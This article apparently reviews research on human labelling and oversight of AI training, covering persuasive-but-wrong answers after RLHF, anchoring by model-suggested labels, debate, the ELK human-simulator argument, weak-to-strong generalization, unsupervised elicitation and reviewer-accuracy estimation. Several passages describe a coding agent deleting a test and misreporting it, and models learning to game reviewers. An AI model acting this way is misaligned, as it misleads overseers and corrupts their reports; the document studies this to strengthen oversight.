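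The model in training saw little of the passage either, because the code cut it off after about 480 tokens. Chandna and colleagues checked the shortened passages with GPT-4o, which classified 86–88% of them as lacking the information needed to answer the question. In their reruns of the original training, the model ended up choosing one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. It could rarely work out the right answer, so it could earn more reward only by arguing more persuasively.

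They then repeated the training with a newer model, Llama 3.1, which reasoned before it answered, and gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again with the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the training reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on the set-up.

The critique also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. In the programming task, they found that the code had truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but they didn't test how much this mattered. They also report the original researchers' defence that they limited the information deliberately because real reviewers don't have time to check long sources.

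That defence has some force, but a developer would normally give a reward model the text it needs. People did approve more of the trained model's wrong answers, but this is better evidence of what happens when the training reward can't reflect the facts than of what RLHF usually does. Oversight pipelines can easily have the same flaw. If a developer rewards a coding agent for its closing report without checking the log of its actions, the agent can get a higher reward by writing a more persuasive report about a test it deleted.

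Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general danger, and say that training on users' feedback has already produced misleading models in real products. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, an increase of 48%. On one benchmark, the responses also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true). These results fit the pattern Wen and colleagues described, although more misleading language doesn't always mean more wrong labels.

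All of this concerns the effects of training, and the models Wen and colleagues used were small and old even in 2024. A current model may persuade reviewers to give wrong labels without any special training.

### An adviser that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people learn to distrust a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser and could change their answers. The adviser was usually GPT-4.5, which the researchers told to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. Some participants also learned the correct answer after each conversation.

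People who received this feedback followed the helpful adviser 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. People who received no feedback followed the helpful adviser 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48% of the time, so they showed no sign of having learned to distrust the adviser that was always wrong.

Feedback didn't fully protect people who were unsure of their own answer. In the first experiment, the fifth question was one the participant had felt unsure about. By then, participants with the unhelpful adviser had seen it get four questions wrong, but it still persuaded 61% of them. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. People could tell that this adviser was often wrong, but not whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

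Most reviewers are like the people who got no feedback, because developers usually ask for labels when they don't have the answers. Developers can provide some feedback by mixing in items with known answers and telling reviewers how they did. The researchers told GPT-4.5 to persuade people and chose questions that people find hard, so these rates show what a model can do under favourable conditions, not how often models mislead reviewers in practice.

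### Suggested labels

A model can influence a label without giving any argument. Many teams save effort by having a model suggest labels for people to check. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how such suggestions affect people's labels in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers.

The main task was to label 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination, using 20 labels such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five reviewers labelled each excerpt, and a label became a gold label if at least three applied it. One group saw no suggestions. Other groups saw GPT-4's labels as a list of "suggested tags", the same list marked as AI-generated, or options already highlighted on the form. The table gives the share of GPT-4's labels that the reviewers also applied, with a range across the three formats.

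| Reviewers who applied the label | No suggestions shown | Suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Psychologists call this pull towards the first plausible answer anchoring. It changed what the conversations appeared to contain, as well as how much reviewers agreed. Without suggestions, 4 excerpts had "basing decisions on data" as a motive in their gold labels, compared with 19 when reviewers saw GPT-4's list.

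The suggestions didn't save time. Reviewers averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without them and between 66 and 91 seconds with them, though part of the difference came from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Reviewers who saw suggestions felt more confident.

Some of the added labels may have been improvements, since a suggestion can remind a reviewer of something they overlooked. The experiment can't show whether they were, because the task was subjective and had no independent answer key. Schroeder and colleagues caution that specialists might be harder to persuade than crowdworkers.

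Whatever their quality, the labels from reviewers who had seen a model's suggestions were a poor test of that model. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that match the answer key with the share of the key's labels that the model finds. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against labels that people had produced alone and 0.79 against labels from reviewers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Llama 3.1's score rose in the same way, from 0.44 to 0.79.

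Suppose a model labels items "harmful" or "harmless" and gets 70% right. Reviewers working alone get 80% right, and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. They match the model when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the time. If the reviewers instead see the model's label first and adopt it in half of the cases where they would have disagreed, agreement rises to 81%. Treating their labels as ground truth would then overstate the model's accuracy by 11 percentage points.

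| | Reviewers work alone | Reviewers see the model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the gold labels | 80% | 75% |
| Model's score against the gold labels | 62% | 81% |
| Score of an equally accurate rival | 62% | 60% |

The gold labels have become less accurate, but the model's score has risen by 19 points. The rival model is equally good, also getting 70% right, but it now looks far worse because its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's. A developer who used this test to choose between them would pick the first model because its outputs had influenced the labels.

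In *Modernizing Ground Truth*, Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) name automation bias (the tendency to go along with a machine) and circular validation as risks of using models to label educational data. Agreement between reviewers doesn't protect against these risks, because seeing the same suggestions makes reviewers agree more.

### Evidence and verdicts

Models can also help reviewers, and the form of the help seems to matter a great deal. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested ten versions of a fact-checking task at Google DeepMind. Reviewers judged whether model-written sentences were accurate, and the researchers compared their answers with labels from more careful reviewers. An automated judge was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, and individual reviewers on 75.1%. But people did better than the automated judge on the 280 sentences where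 it was least confident.

The researchers therefore tested different kinds of help on those 280 sentences. When reviewers saw only the search results and quotations that the automated judge had found, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the judge had labeled correctly. The evidence did not lower their accuracy on sentences the judge had labeled incorrectly, where they scored 64.0% with it and 61.5% without help.

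Showing reviewers the automated judge's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy to about 86% on sentences the judge had got right, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided people on sentences the judge had got wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Showing a verdict with a confidence score also led people to rely too much on the verdict. Jain and colleagues had warned participants that the verdict could be wrong, but the warning evidently didn't prevent this overreliance.

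The best system let the automated judge decide the cases it was confident about and gave the rest to several reviewers, who saw the evidence but not the verdict. It was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 89.3% when the reviewers had no help. In a later round, reviewers from the same pool had become more practised. The evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the verdict and confidence score made them less accurate than working alone. A reviewer who knows more than the judge about an item has little to gain from its opinion and can still be misled by it.

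### Critiques and debates

Reviewers can't always check the evidence themselves. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied this situation with high-school graduates who judged a model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Each person saw four correct and four wrong answers, with one of five kinds of explanation.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
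|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The one-sided argument made people more willing to accept any answer. Adding a critique seemed to help them reject wrong answers while still accepting more of the right ones than people who saw no explanation. But each group had only 25 people, who together made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the fall in the share of wrong answers accepted, from 54.2% to 46.9%, could easily be chance.

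In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a reviewer decides between them. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, using two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as the debaters. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate. It fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

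The improvement after a debate is statistically significant, but its size partly reflects the low starting point. Final accuracy differed by nine percentage points between groups of about 90 and 80 people, a gap that could be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) strengthens the case for debate. It also found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing from one adviser, based on 448 sessions of each kind.

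Other results are mixed. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, a one-round debate neither helped nor harmed reviewers, who may have ignored it. Carro and colleagues note that short debates didn't help in early experiments on reading questions. Debates did better than a single adviser when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see, but without that advantage they didn't consistently beat asking the judge directly.

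Carro and colleagues got their best results by combining several people's separate judgements after a debate. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Accuracy did not improve when people discussed the debate with each other (63.0% before, 62.2% after). Even in the best result, about a third of the labels were wrong, so a debate can improve a label on a hard question but does not make it safe to treat as ground truth.

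OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model trained to find faults in other models' work, had similarly limited success. Jain and colleagues report that it did better than individual people, but that a person working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

### Labelling blind

The simplest protection against anchoring is blind labelling, in which reviewers record their own label before they see the model's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied less on a machine's advice if they had to make their own decision first. The engineers who audited SWE-Bench Pro for OpenAI worked this way.

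A team can label blind and still use a model's help. The reviewer can commit to a label, look at the evidence the model has found, and then revise the label if there is a good reason. The pipeline should store both versions so that the team can test the model against the first labels, which the model's suggestions didn't influence, and examine the items where the reviewer changed their mind.

A team that can't hide the model's suggestions on every item can hide them on a random sample. If reviewers apply 40% of the model's labels when they can't see them and over 80% when they can, as in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, the team knows its reviewers are mostly following the suggestions.

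Protecting reviewers from a persuasive output is harder because they have to judge that output. They can still do some of the work before they read the model's justification. For a reading question, they can first choose an answer from the passage. For a program, they can write tests based on the problem description, including the large or unusual inputs that Wen and colleagues' reviewers tended to leave out. For an agent's transcript, they can start with the list of changed files. A reviewer who did that in the deleted-test case would know the test was gone before reading that the agent had "converted" it.

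## What does a model learn from mistaken labels?

An output that misleads a reviewer produces one wrong label, but a developer may then train a model on that label and thousands of others. The harm depends partly on how many labels are wrong, but more on whether the mistakes follow a pattern. Random mistakes have little effect on a model trained on enough labels, but if reviewers keep making the same mistake on the same kind of item, the model learns the mistake as part of the task.

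### Random and recurring mistakes

Suppose a training set includes 1,000 transcripts in which an agent deleted a test and misreported it. All 1,000 are harmful, but reviewers labelled 200 of them "harmless". In 200 of the transcripts, the agent's closing report contains a green tick.

The reviewers might have made their 200 mistakes by being careless, with a 20% chance of a slip on any transcript, or by always trusting the tick while being careful about everything else.

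| Transcripts | Labelled "harmful" by careless reviewers | Labelled "harmful" by reviewers who trust the tick |
|---|---|---|
| 200 with a tick | about 160 | 0 |
| 800 without a tick | about 640 | 800 |
| All 1,000 | about 800 | 800 |

Both sets of labels are 80% accurate. A model trained to predict labels does best when its probabilities match the share of similar items that got each label. From the careless reviewers, it learns that these transcripts have an 80% chance of being labelled "harmful", with or without a tick. If the developer counts anything above 50% as harmful, the model classifies all 1,000 correctly, making it more accurate than the reviewers. From the other reviewers, it learns to predict "harmless" whenever a transcript has a tick. More labels from these reviewers would only reinforce this error.

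A recurring mistake can do damage even if reviewers make it less than half the time. Suppose they miss 40% of the harmful transcripts that contain a tick and none of the others. The model still gives the ticked ones a 60% chance of being harmful, so it classifies them correctly. But if the developer uses the predicted chance of "harmless" as a reward, an agent that misreports its work gets 0.4 with a tick and almost 0 without one, so training would teach it to add ticks.

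Random mistakes also make each label less informative. If reviewers flip a share ρ of their labels at random, the average difference between the labels of good and bad items shrinks to 1 − 2ρ times its original size. A developer then needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2ρ)² times as many labels to learn the same thing, which is 2.8 times as many when 20% of labels are flipped and 25 times as many when 40% are.

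A model can also memorise individual wrong labels instead of averaging over them. In *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback—truth gap*, Schonfeld and Wisnia (2026) randomly flipped 40% of the labels in several datasets and trained neural networks on them. The networks' accuracy on their training labels rose faster than their accuracy on new examples, and the gap kept growing as they memorised the flipped labels. The gap disappeared when no labels were flipped. Several of these datasets have only a few hundred rows, so the networks had few examples to average over, but a large language model trained for many passes over a few thousand labels might also memorise the wrong ones.

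### Predicting the reviewer instead of the truth

Recurring mistakes could also teach a model a more general rule, to give whatever answer a reviewer would give. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published by the Alignment Research Center, contains the best-known version of this argument.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its prediction model predicts what the vault's camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. Some plans would tamper with the camera, so that the video shows a diamond after a thief has taken it. To predict that video correctly, the prediction model must contain some information about the tampering. The developers therefore add a "reporter", which is supposed to use this information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter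 on answers from people who watch the videos.

The training could produce a direct translator, which reports the information the prediction model has about the diamond, or a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the video would believe. Suppose people label 10,000 videos and mislabel 100 because the footage is misleading. Both reporters match the labels on the other 9,900, but only the human simulator matches them on those 100. Because training rewards matching the labels, those 100 errors lead it to favour the human simulator.

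If the same people labelled a million videos, the number of labels the direct translator fails to match would rise from 100 to 10,000, so collecting more labels doesn't help. The argument doesn't apply to careless slips, because a human simulator can't predict those either.

The argument assumes that the model has information about the truth and predicts people well enough to copy their mistakes. To simplify the analysis, Christiano and colleagues also assume that the prediction model and the people both make inferences with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. They accept that real models are messier but doubt that this would make honest reporters easier to train. They count a training method as a failure if they can describe one plausible situation in which it would produce a human simulator. The argument therefore shows that training on human labels could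 go wrong in this way, but not how often it does.

Even perfect labels may not be enough to produce the direct translator. The two reporters would match them equally well, so the result would depend on which one training happened to find. Christiano and colleagues consider this the harder problem and spend most of their report on it. If they could make training favour the direct translator when the labels are perfect, it would still do so when a small share of the labels were wrong.

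They are fairly optimistic about making mistakes rare enough. A developer could penalise an answer only when a reviewer is confident that another answer is better. A second model could point out how the reviewer might be wrong, so that the reviewer can decline to judge doubtful items. The developer could also look for the few labels that push the model most strongly towards simulating people, and recheck or discard them. But the required accuracy could be extreme. In one of their examples, a developer collects a billion labels without an error. By comparison, at least one in six tasks in SWE-bench Verified was flawed even after three developers had screened each one.

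Another reply is to get labels from someone who knows what happened. A person could operate the vault, try to fool the viewers, and then record the true answer, much as AI companies use synthetic attacks to test their monitors. Such labels would penalise a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates an expert who checks for every trick a person could devise. That reporter would still miss tricks that no person understands.

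The Alignment Research Center later ran a contest for solutions, and one strategy in its *ELK prize results* is to reward reporters that are sensitive to what is really happening. If the diamond is safe in one situation and the camera is hacked in another, but both produce the same video, a human simulator gives the same answers in both. A reporter whose answers differ must be using something other than the video.

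### Students that outperform their teachers

Researchers can use questions with known answers to test how much a model copies its supervisor's mistakes. In OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (December 2023), a small model took the place of the human reviewer. It labelled the training data, and a much larger model, the student, learned from those labels.

EleutherAI, a research group that has also studied the method, gives the usual measure of success:

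performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

The ceiling is the large model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor gets 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied every label its supervisor gave, including the mistakes, would recover none of it.

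Students usually scored above 0. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model. They added a training term that encourages the student to be confident in its own answers, even when those conflict with the labels, and the student came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. Without such additions, students fell far short of their ceiling.

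The hopeful explanation is that a large model has already learned much of what makes an answer correct, so the labels only need to show it which task to do. But large models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so human mistakes may be much easier for them to predict, and therefore to copy, than the mistakes of a small model like GPT-2.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error and concludes that the supervisor still needs to be reasonably accurate and well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. It also concludes that a student trained too long starts to fit the supervisor's mistakes.

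Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that two equally accurate supervisors can produce very different students. Under their assumptions, a student inherits only those mistakes that it is able to represent:

student's error = error with perfect labels + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent.

In their example, the supervisor's average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These numbers fit a student with an error of 2 on perfect labels and a supervisor whose error has two parts, of sizes 1 and 4. If the student can represent only the smaller part, it has an error of 2 + 1 = 3 and does better than its supervisor. If it can represent only the larger part, it has an error of 2 + 4 = 6 and does worse.

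A student model can represent a labelling mistake caused by a green tick, because the tick appears in the transcript, but it can't learn a rule based on a reviewer's bad mood, which doesn't appear there. Li and Cai also prove that even unlimited unlabelled data isn't always enough to identify which supervisor to use, but that a limited number of correct labels is. Their results cover simple linear learners, so they are only a guide to how large neural networks behave.

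### Critiques in place of labels

A supervisor who can't tell whether an answer is right may still notice that it skips a step. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore used small models to provide criticism instead of labels. A strong model answered a question, a weaker one criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. The table shows the percentage of questions the strong model got right in one attempt, and the percentage it got right at least once in 16 attempts.

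| Test | One attempt, alone | One attempt, with critique | 16 attempts, alone | 16 attempts, with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 50.5 | 52.0 | 83.8 | 90.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 61.6 | 72.1 | 77.8 | 90.8 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (mathematics) | 71.7 | 75.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |

The strong model improved on the mathematics problems even though the critic could solve only 40% of them by itself. But the gain on one attempt was just two problems out of 60. The gains over 16 attempts were larger but are less useful in practice, because someone without the answer key wouldn't know which attempt to pick.

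Some of the benefit probably came from the chance to revise. Jin and colleagues also had the strong model revise its instruction-following answers using critiques that had earlier turned a right answer into a wrong one, where such critiques existed. Over 16 attempts, it still scored 88.0%, compared with 77.8% without revising. On the science questions, it scored slightly lower with this kind of critique (83.3%) than with none (83.8%).

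Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to give the improved answers without the critique. To keep bad advice out of the training data, they used a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. This filter requires an answer key, so the method still needs correct labels, although it reduces what the supervisor has to know.

Jin and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues, which found that strong models given ordinary weak-to-strong training behaved well on questions their supervisor understood but remained misaligned on questions it didn't. A developer who tested only the first kind of question would miss the misalignment.

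### Training without human labels

If a large model can already recognize a correct answer, a developer might not need the supervisor. In June 2025, Anthropic and others introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method that has a model label its own training data (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*). Wen had earlier led the experiment in which training made a model's wrong answers more convincing to reviewers.

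ICM starts with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training, and a set of unlabelled claims. It looks for a set of true-or-false labels with a high score on

U = α × P − I.

P is mutual predictability. To calculate it, the program hides one label at a time, shows the model all the others, and records the probability the model assigns to the hidden label. P is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. I is the number of logical contradictions among the labels, and α sets the balance between P and I.

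Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of opposing claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, or the reverse, and that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, or the reverse. One claim in each pair must be true, but logic alone doesn't determine which. Labelling honesty and correct code as the harmless options fits a single idea the model already has, so each label helps to predict the others. If the model gives each of the four labels a probability of 90%, P is 4 × ln 0.9 = −0.42. Labelling honesty and cheating as the harmless options fits no familiar idea. If each label then has a probability of only 50%, P falls to −2.77. Labelling every claim "true" would also be easy to predict, but it would create two contradictions, which I is included to prevent.

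Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM gives about eight items random labels and then repeats four steps:

1. Choose an item, with a strong preference for unlabelled items that are logically related to labelled ones.
2. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of all the other labels.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of labelling the two conflicting items and choose the one with the best score.
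4. Keep the change if it raises U. If it lowers U by an amount d, keep it anyway with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on.

The last step lets the search recover from a bad start. The search has about a 90% chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 1 when the temperature is 10, but only a 37% chance when the temperature is 1. The developer then trains the model on the finished labels or puts them in its prompt as examples.

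This table shows the accuracy of Llama models after training on different labels. The first column uses the correct labels where they exist. For the preference task, it uses crowdsourced labels from one reviewer per item.

| Task | Correct or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
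| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% (human) | 65.2% | 68.0% |

The blog post task is the clearest case of people being worse supervisors than the model. Five reviewers tried to tell which of two posts was written by a man and which by a woman, and got only 60% right. Wen and colleagues chose the task to study an ability that pretrained models already have, not to improve gender prediction.

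On the preference task, ICM's labels beat the crowdsourced ones by 2.5 percentage points, a modest lead on 933 test items. The test's answer key was itself a majority vote of four people. Labels from GPT-4o did about as well as the crowdsourced labels. Wen and colleagues suggest this may be because GPT-4o learned to judge helpfulness from human labels, and the quality of those labels limits how well it can do.

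They then used a faster version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with Anthropic's own high-quality human labels. The two did equally well on average, though the assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. A reward model for Claude 4 Opus did the scoring, so the result doesn't show which assistant people would have preferred.

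Good human labels still worked better for the stronger model. When Wen and colleagues tested the reward models directly, the Claude 4 Sonnet version trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the ICM version. On two especially hard sets of questions, the model trained on human labels scored 66%, while most of the others scored close to chance.

### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM was bound to fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun". That poem was always the right answer. The model's only instruction was to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because a pretrained model can't infer this person's taste from what it knows about good poetry.

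A developer who trained on the person's labels could easily teach a model this preference, since "choose the poem with the sun in it" is a very simple rule. "Approve the transcript with the green tick" is just as easy to learn, and the labels alone don't show that the first rule is a legitimate preference and the second a mistake. ICM doesn't use the reviewers' labels, so it avoids learning their mistake but also can't learn what they want.

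### Later tests of ICM

Two follow-up studies, both co-written by Fabien Roger, one of ICM's developers, make the method look less remarkable. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues compared ICM with much simpler procedures on the same data. They measured the gap between a model's accuracy with no examples in its prompt and its accuracy with many correctly labelled ones. Examples with random labels closed 53–93% of that gap. A method that repeatedly fed the model's own predictions back as examples, after removing contradictions, closed 83–100%.

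So on familiar tasks, a small number of labels may do little more than show the model what kind of question it is answering, and it may hardly matter whether they are right. But when Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, correct labels improved accuracy by around 10 percentage points, while the simple unsupervised methods gained less, and in most cases nothing. A model probably learns new things from a large training set instead of only drawing on what it already knows. If so, it could also learn new mistakes from a large set of mistaken labels.

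Shrivastava and colleagues also found problems with the original experiments. On the task about common misconceptions, the rule against contradictions had used the correct answers to decide which labels had to match, so the method had partial access to those answers. On the blog posts, the untrained model was already about 75% accurate, compared with the 65% that Wen and colleagues had reported, perhaps because of a better prompt. That is still more accurate than the human reviewers, but it leaves little for ICM to add. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on the preference task, accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to 46%, and someone without correct labels wouldn't have known when to stop.

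*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that ICM, debate and similar techniques all work by searching for the set of answers to which the pretrained model assigns the highest joint probability. They succeed when the model's predictions are already close to the truth. They can fail because a false belief can be just as coherent as a true one, particularly if many people hold it.

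Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, looked for such failures in a substitute for ICM that needs less compute, and in other methods that need no labels for the task. In one test, they added to each maths problem a remark that a character agreed with one randomly chosen solution, and most methods' accuracy dropped by more than 10 percentage points. In another, they asked whether political statements were true, and most methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their truth.

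Removing human labels therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will report the truth rather than someone's beliefs. The model can represent what a character thinks, or which side a statement favours, more prominently than whether the statement is correct.

Canavan and colleagues also tried to separate safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. This is close to the job of a real monitor, where very few of the sequences it checks are malicious. They measured how often a method ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 50%. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, only one method scored above 75%. That method had learned from correct labels on a much easier task, judging which of two numbers is larger. It scored 87% with a large Llama model but only 67% with a small one.

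These experiments used older models that answered without reasoning first, so current models might do better. But Canavan and colleagues could see the failures only because they had correct labels for the test items. A team using this kind of method to catch misconduct too subtle for people to notice would not have those labels, and might not learn that the method had failed until the misconduct had caused harm.

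## How can a reviewer's accuracy be estimated without an answer key?

A team with no correct labels can compare its reviewers with another source of labels, such as a monitor. But a disagreement between the two doesn't show which one is wrong, and a good monitor can look bad because the reviewer is less accurate.

In an invented example, a reviewer and a monitor judge the same 1,000 transcripts, of which 100 are harmful. The reviewer has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%, while the monitor has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%. Their errors are independent, so the monitor is no more likely to be wrong on a transcript the reviewer got wrong than on one the reviewer got right. The table contains fractions because it shows the average result.

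| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flagged | 66.5 | 0.9 | 67.4 |
| Only the monitor flagged | 28.5 | 17.1 | 45.6 |
| Only the reviewer flagged | 3.5 | 44.1 | 47.6 |
| Neither flagged | 1.5 | 837.9 | 839.4 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The team sees only the last column. If it treats the reviewer's labels as ground truth, it finds that the monitor flagged 67.4 of the 115 "harmful" transcripts, an apparent sensitivity of 59%. Even a perfect monitor would score only 61%, because it would flag 70 of the 115, while a monitor that copied the reviewer's labels, including the mistakes, would score 100%.

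The reviewer's false alarms cause the whole drop. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, derive formulas for this problem in medical testing. When errors are independent, their result for sensitivity amounts to

shortfall = share of the reviewer's flags that are false alarms × (monitor's sensitivity + monitor's specificity − 1).

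Of the reviewer's 115 flags, 45 are false alarms, so the monitor's apparent sensitivity is too low by 0.391 × 0.93, or 36 percentage points. If the reviewer never raised a false alarm, the apparent sensitivity would be correct even though the reviewer missed 30% of the harmful transcripts. Those misses lower the monitor's apparent specificity, from 98% to 94.8%.

If the team swaps the roles and scores the reviewer against the monitor, the reviewer's apparent sensitivity is 60%, so the totals don't show that the monitor is much better. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, warns about such comparisons in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) and advises test makers to report "agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity when the standard of comparison is unreliable.

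### Planted items

The most direct solution is to give the reviewer some items that the team made itself, so it already knows the answers. Anthropic did this by planting dangerous commands among ordinary permission prompts.

A small number of planted items gives only a rough estimate. With 14 of them, a reviewer whose true sensitivity is 70% could easily score from about 45% to 95%. To reduce the margin of error to five percentage points, the team would need about 320 planted items.

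The planted items also have to resemble the real ones. If a team plants transcripts in which an agent crudely deletes a test, it learns only how well reviewers catch crude deletions. The FDA calls this spectrum bias, and notes that leaving out difficult cases makes a test look better than it will be in use. Reviewers must also not know which items are planted, or they may take more care over them.

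Items known to be harmless are harder to plant, because someone has to be sure that a transcript contains no subtle harm. But if harm is rare, nearly every transcript in a random sample is harmless, so a reviewer who flags 5% of the sample can't have a false-alarm rate much above 5%.

### Correcting for known error rates

A team that knows a reviewer's error rates can use them to correct the totals. The reviewer flags some harmful items and some harmless ones, so

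observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate,

where the false-alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity. Rearranged, this gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate).

The reviewer in the example flagged 11.5% of the transcripts, so the true rate is (11.5 − 5) / (70 − 5), or 10%.

The same formula can be used to estimate the monitor's sensitivity. The reviewer flagged 59.6% of the 113 transcripts that the monitor flagged. Applying the formula gives an estimate that 84.1% of them, or about 95, were harmful, so the monitor caught about 95 of the 100 harmful transcripts. This second calculation is valid only if the reviewer and the monitor make independent errors, because it assumes the reviewer is as accurate on the transcripts the monitor flagged as on the rest.

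In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) used planted items and this formula to check the labels in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that an image-recognition model had repeatedly failed to classify. About half of the images come from ImageNet, a large collection that people have relabelled twice. For the other half, Guo had one reviewer judge 200 labels without seeing any model's answers. The reviewer could decide on 143 and called 41% of those wrong.

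Guo had mixed in 30 ImageNet images on which both earlier relabellings agreed, half with correct labels and half with wrong ones. The reviewer decided on 29 of these. They accepted all 15 correct labels, but also 4 of the 14 wrong ones. That is a sensitivity of 71% for wrong labels, with no false alarms, so the corrected share is

(41% − 0%) / (71% − 0%) = 57%.

The 95% interval is wide, from 40% to 90%, largely because the correction depends on few planted images. The true share could also be higher than the formula's estimate, since images on which two relabellings agree are probably easier than average. The reviewer gave the same answer both times on all 12 repeated images that they decided twice, so checking only reliability would have revealed no problem.

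Error rates measured on one kind of item may not apply to another. Guo also had two automated judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, examine a sample of the benchmark, and counted a label as wrong if both rejected it. The relabelling showed that 32.4% of the labels on 323 ImageNet images were wrong. When Guo corrected the judges' results using their error rates on random ImageNet images, the estimate was also 32.4%, but using their error rates on two sets of images that models had found difficult gave estimates of 5.8% and 14.1%.

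The correction becomes useless when a judge can barely distinguish good items from bad ones. On another benchmark, ImageNet-A, the two judges together caught only 1 of the 14 wrong labels that the human reviewer had found. This made the formula's denominator just 0.06, so small changes in the numerator greatly changed the result. The formula gave an estimate of 43% wrong labels, with an interval from 16% to 70%, although the reviewer had marked only 10% as wrong.

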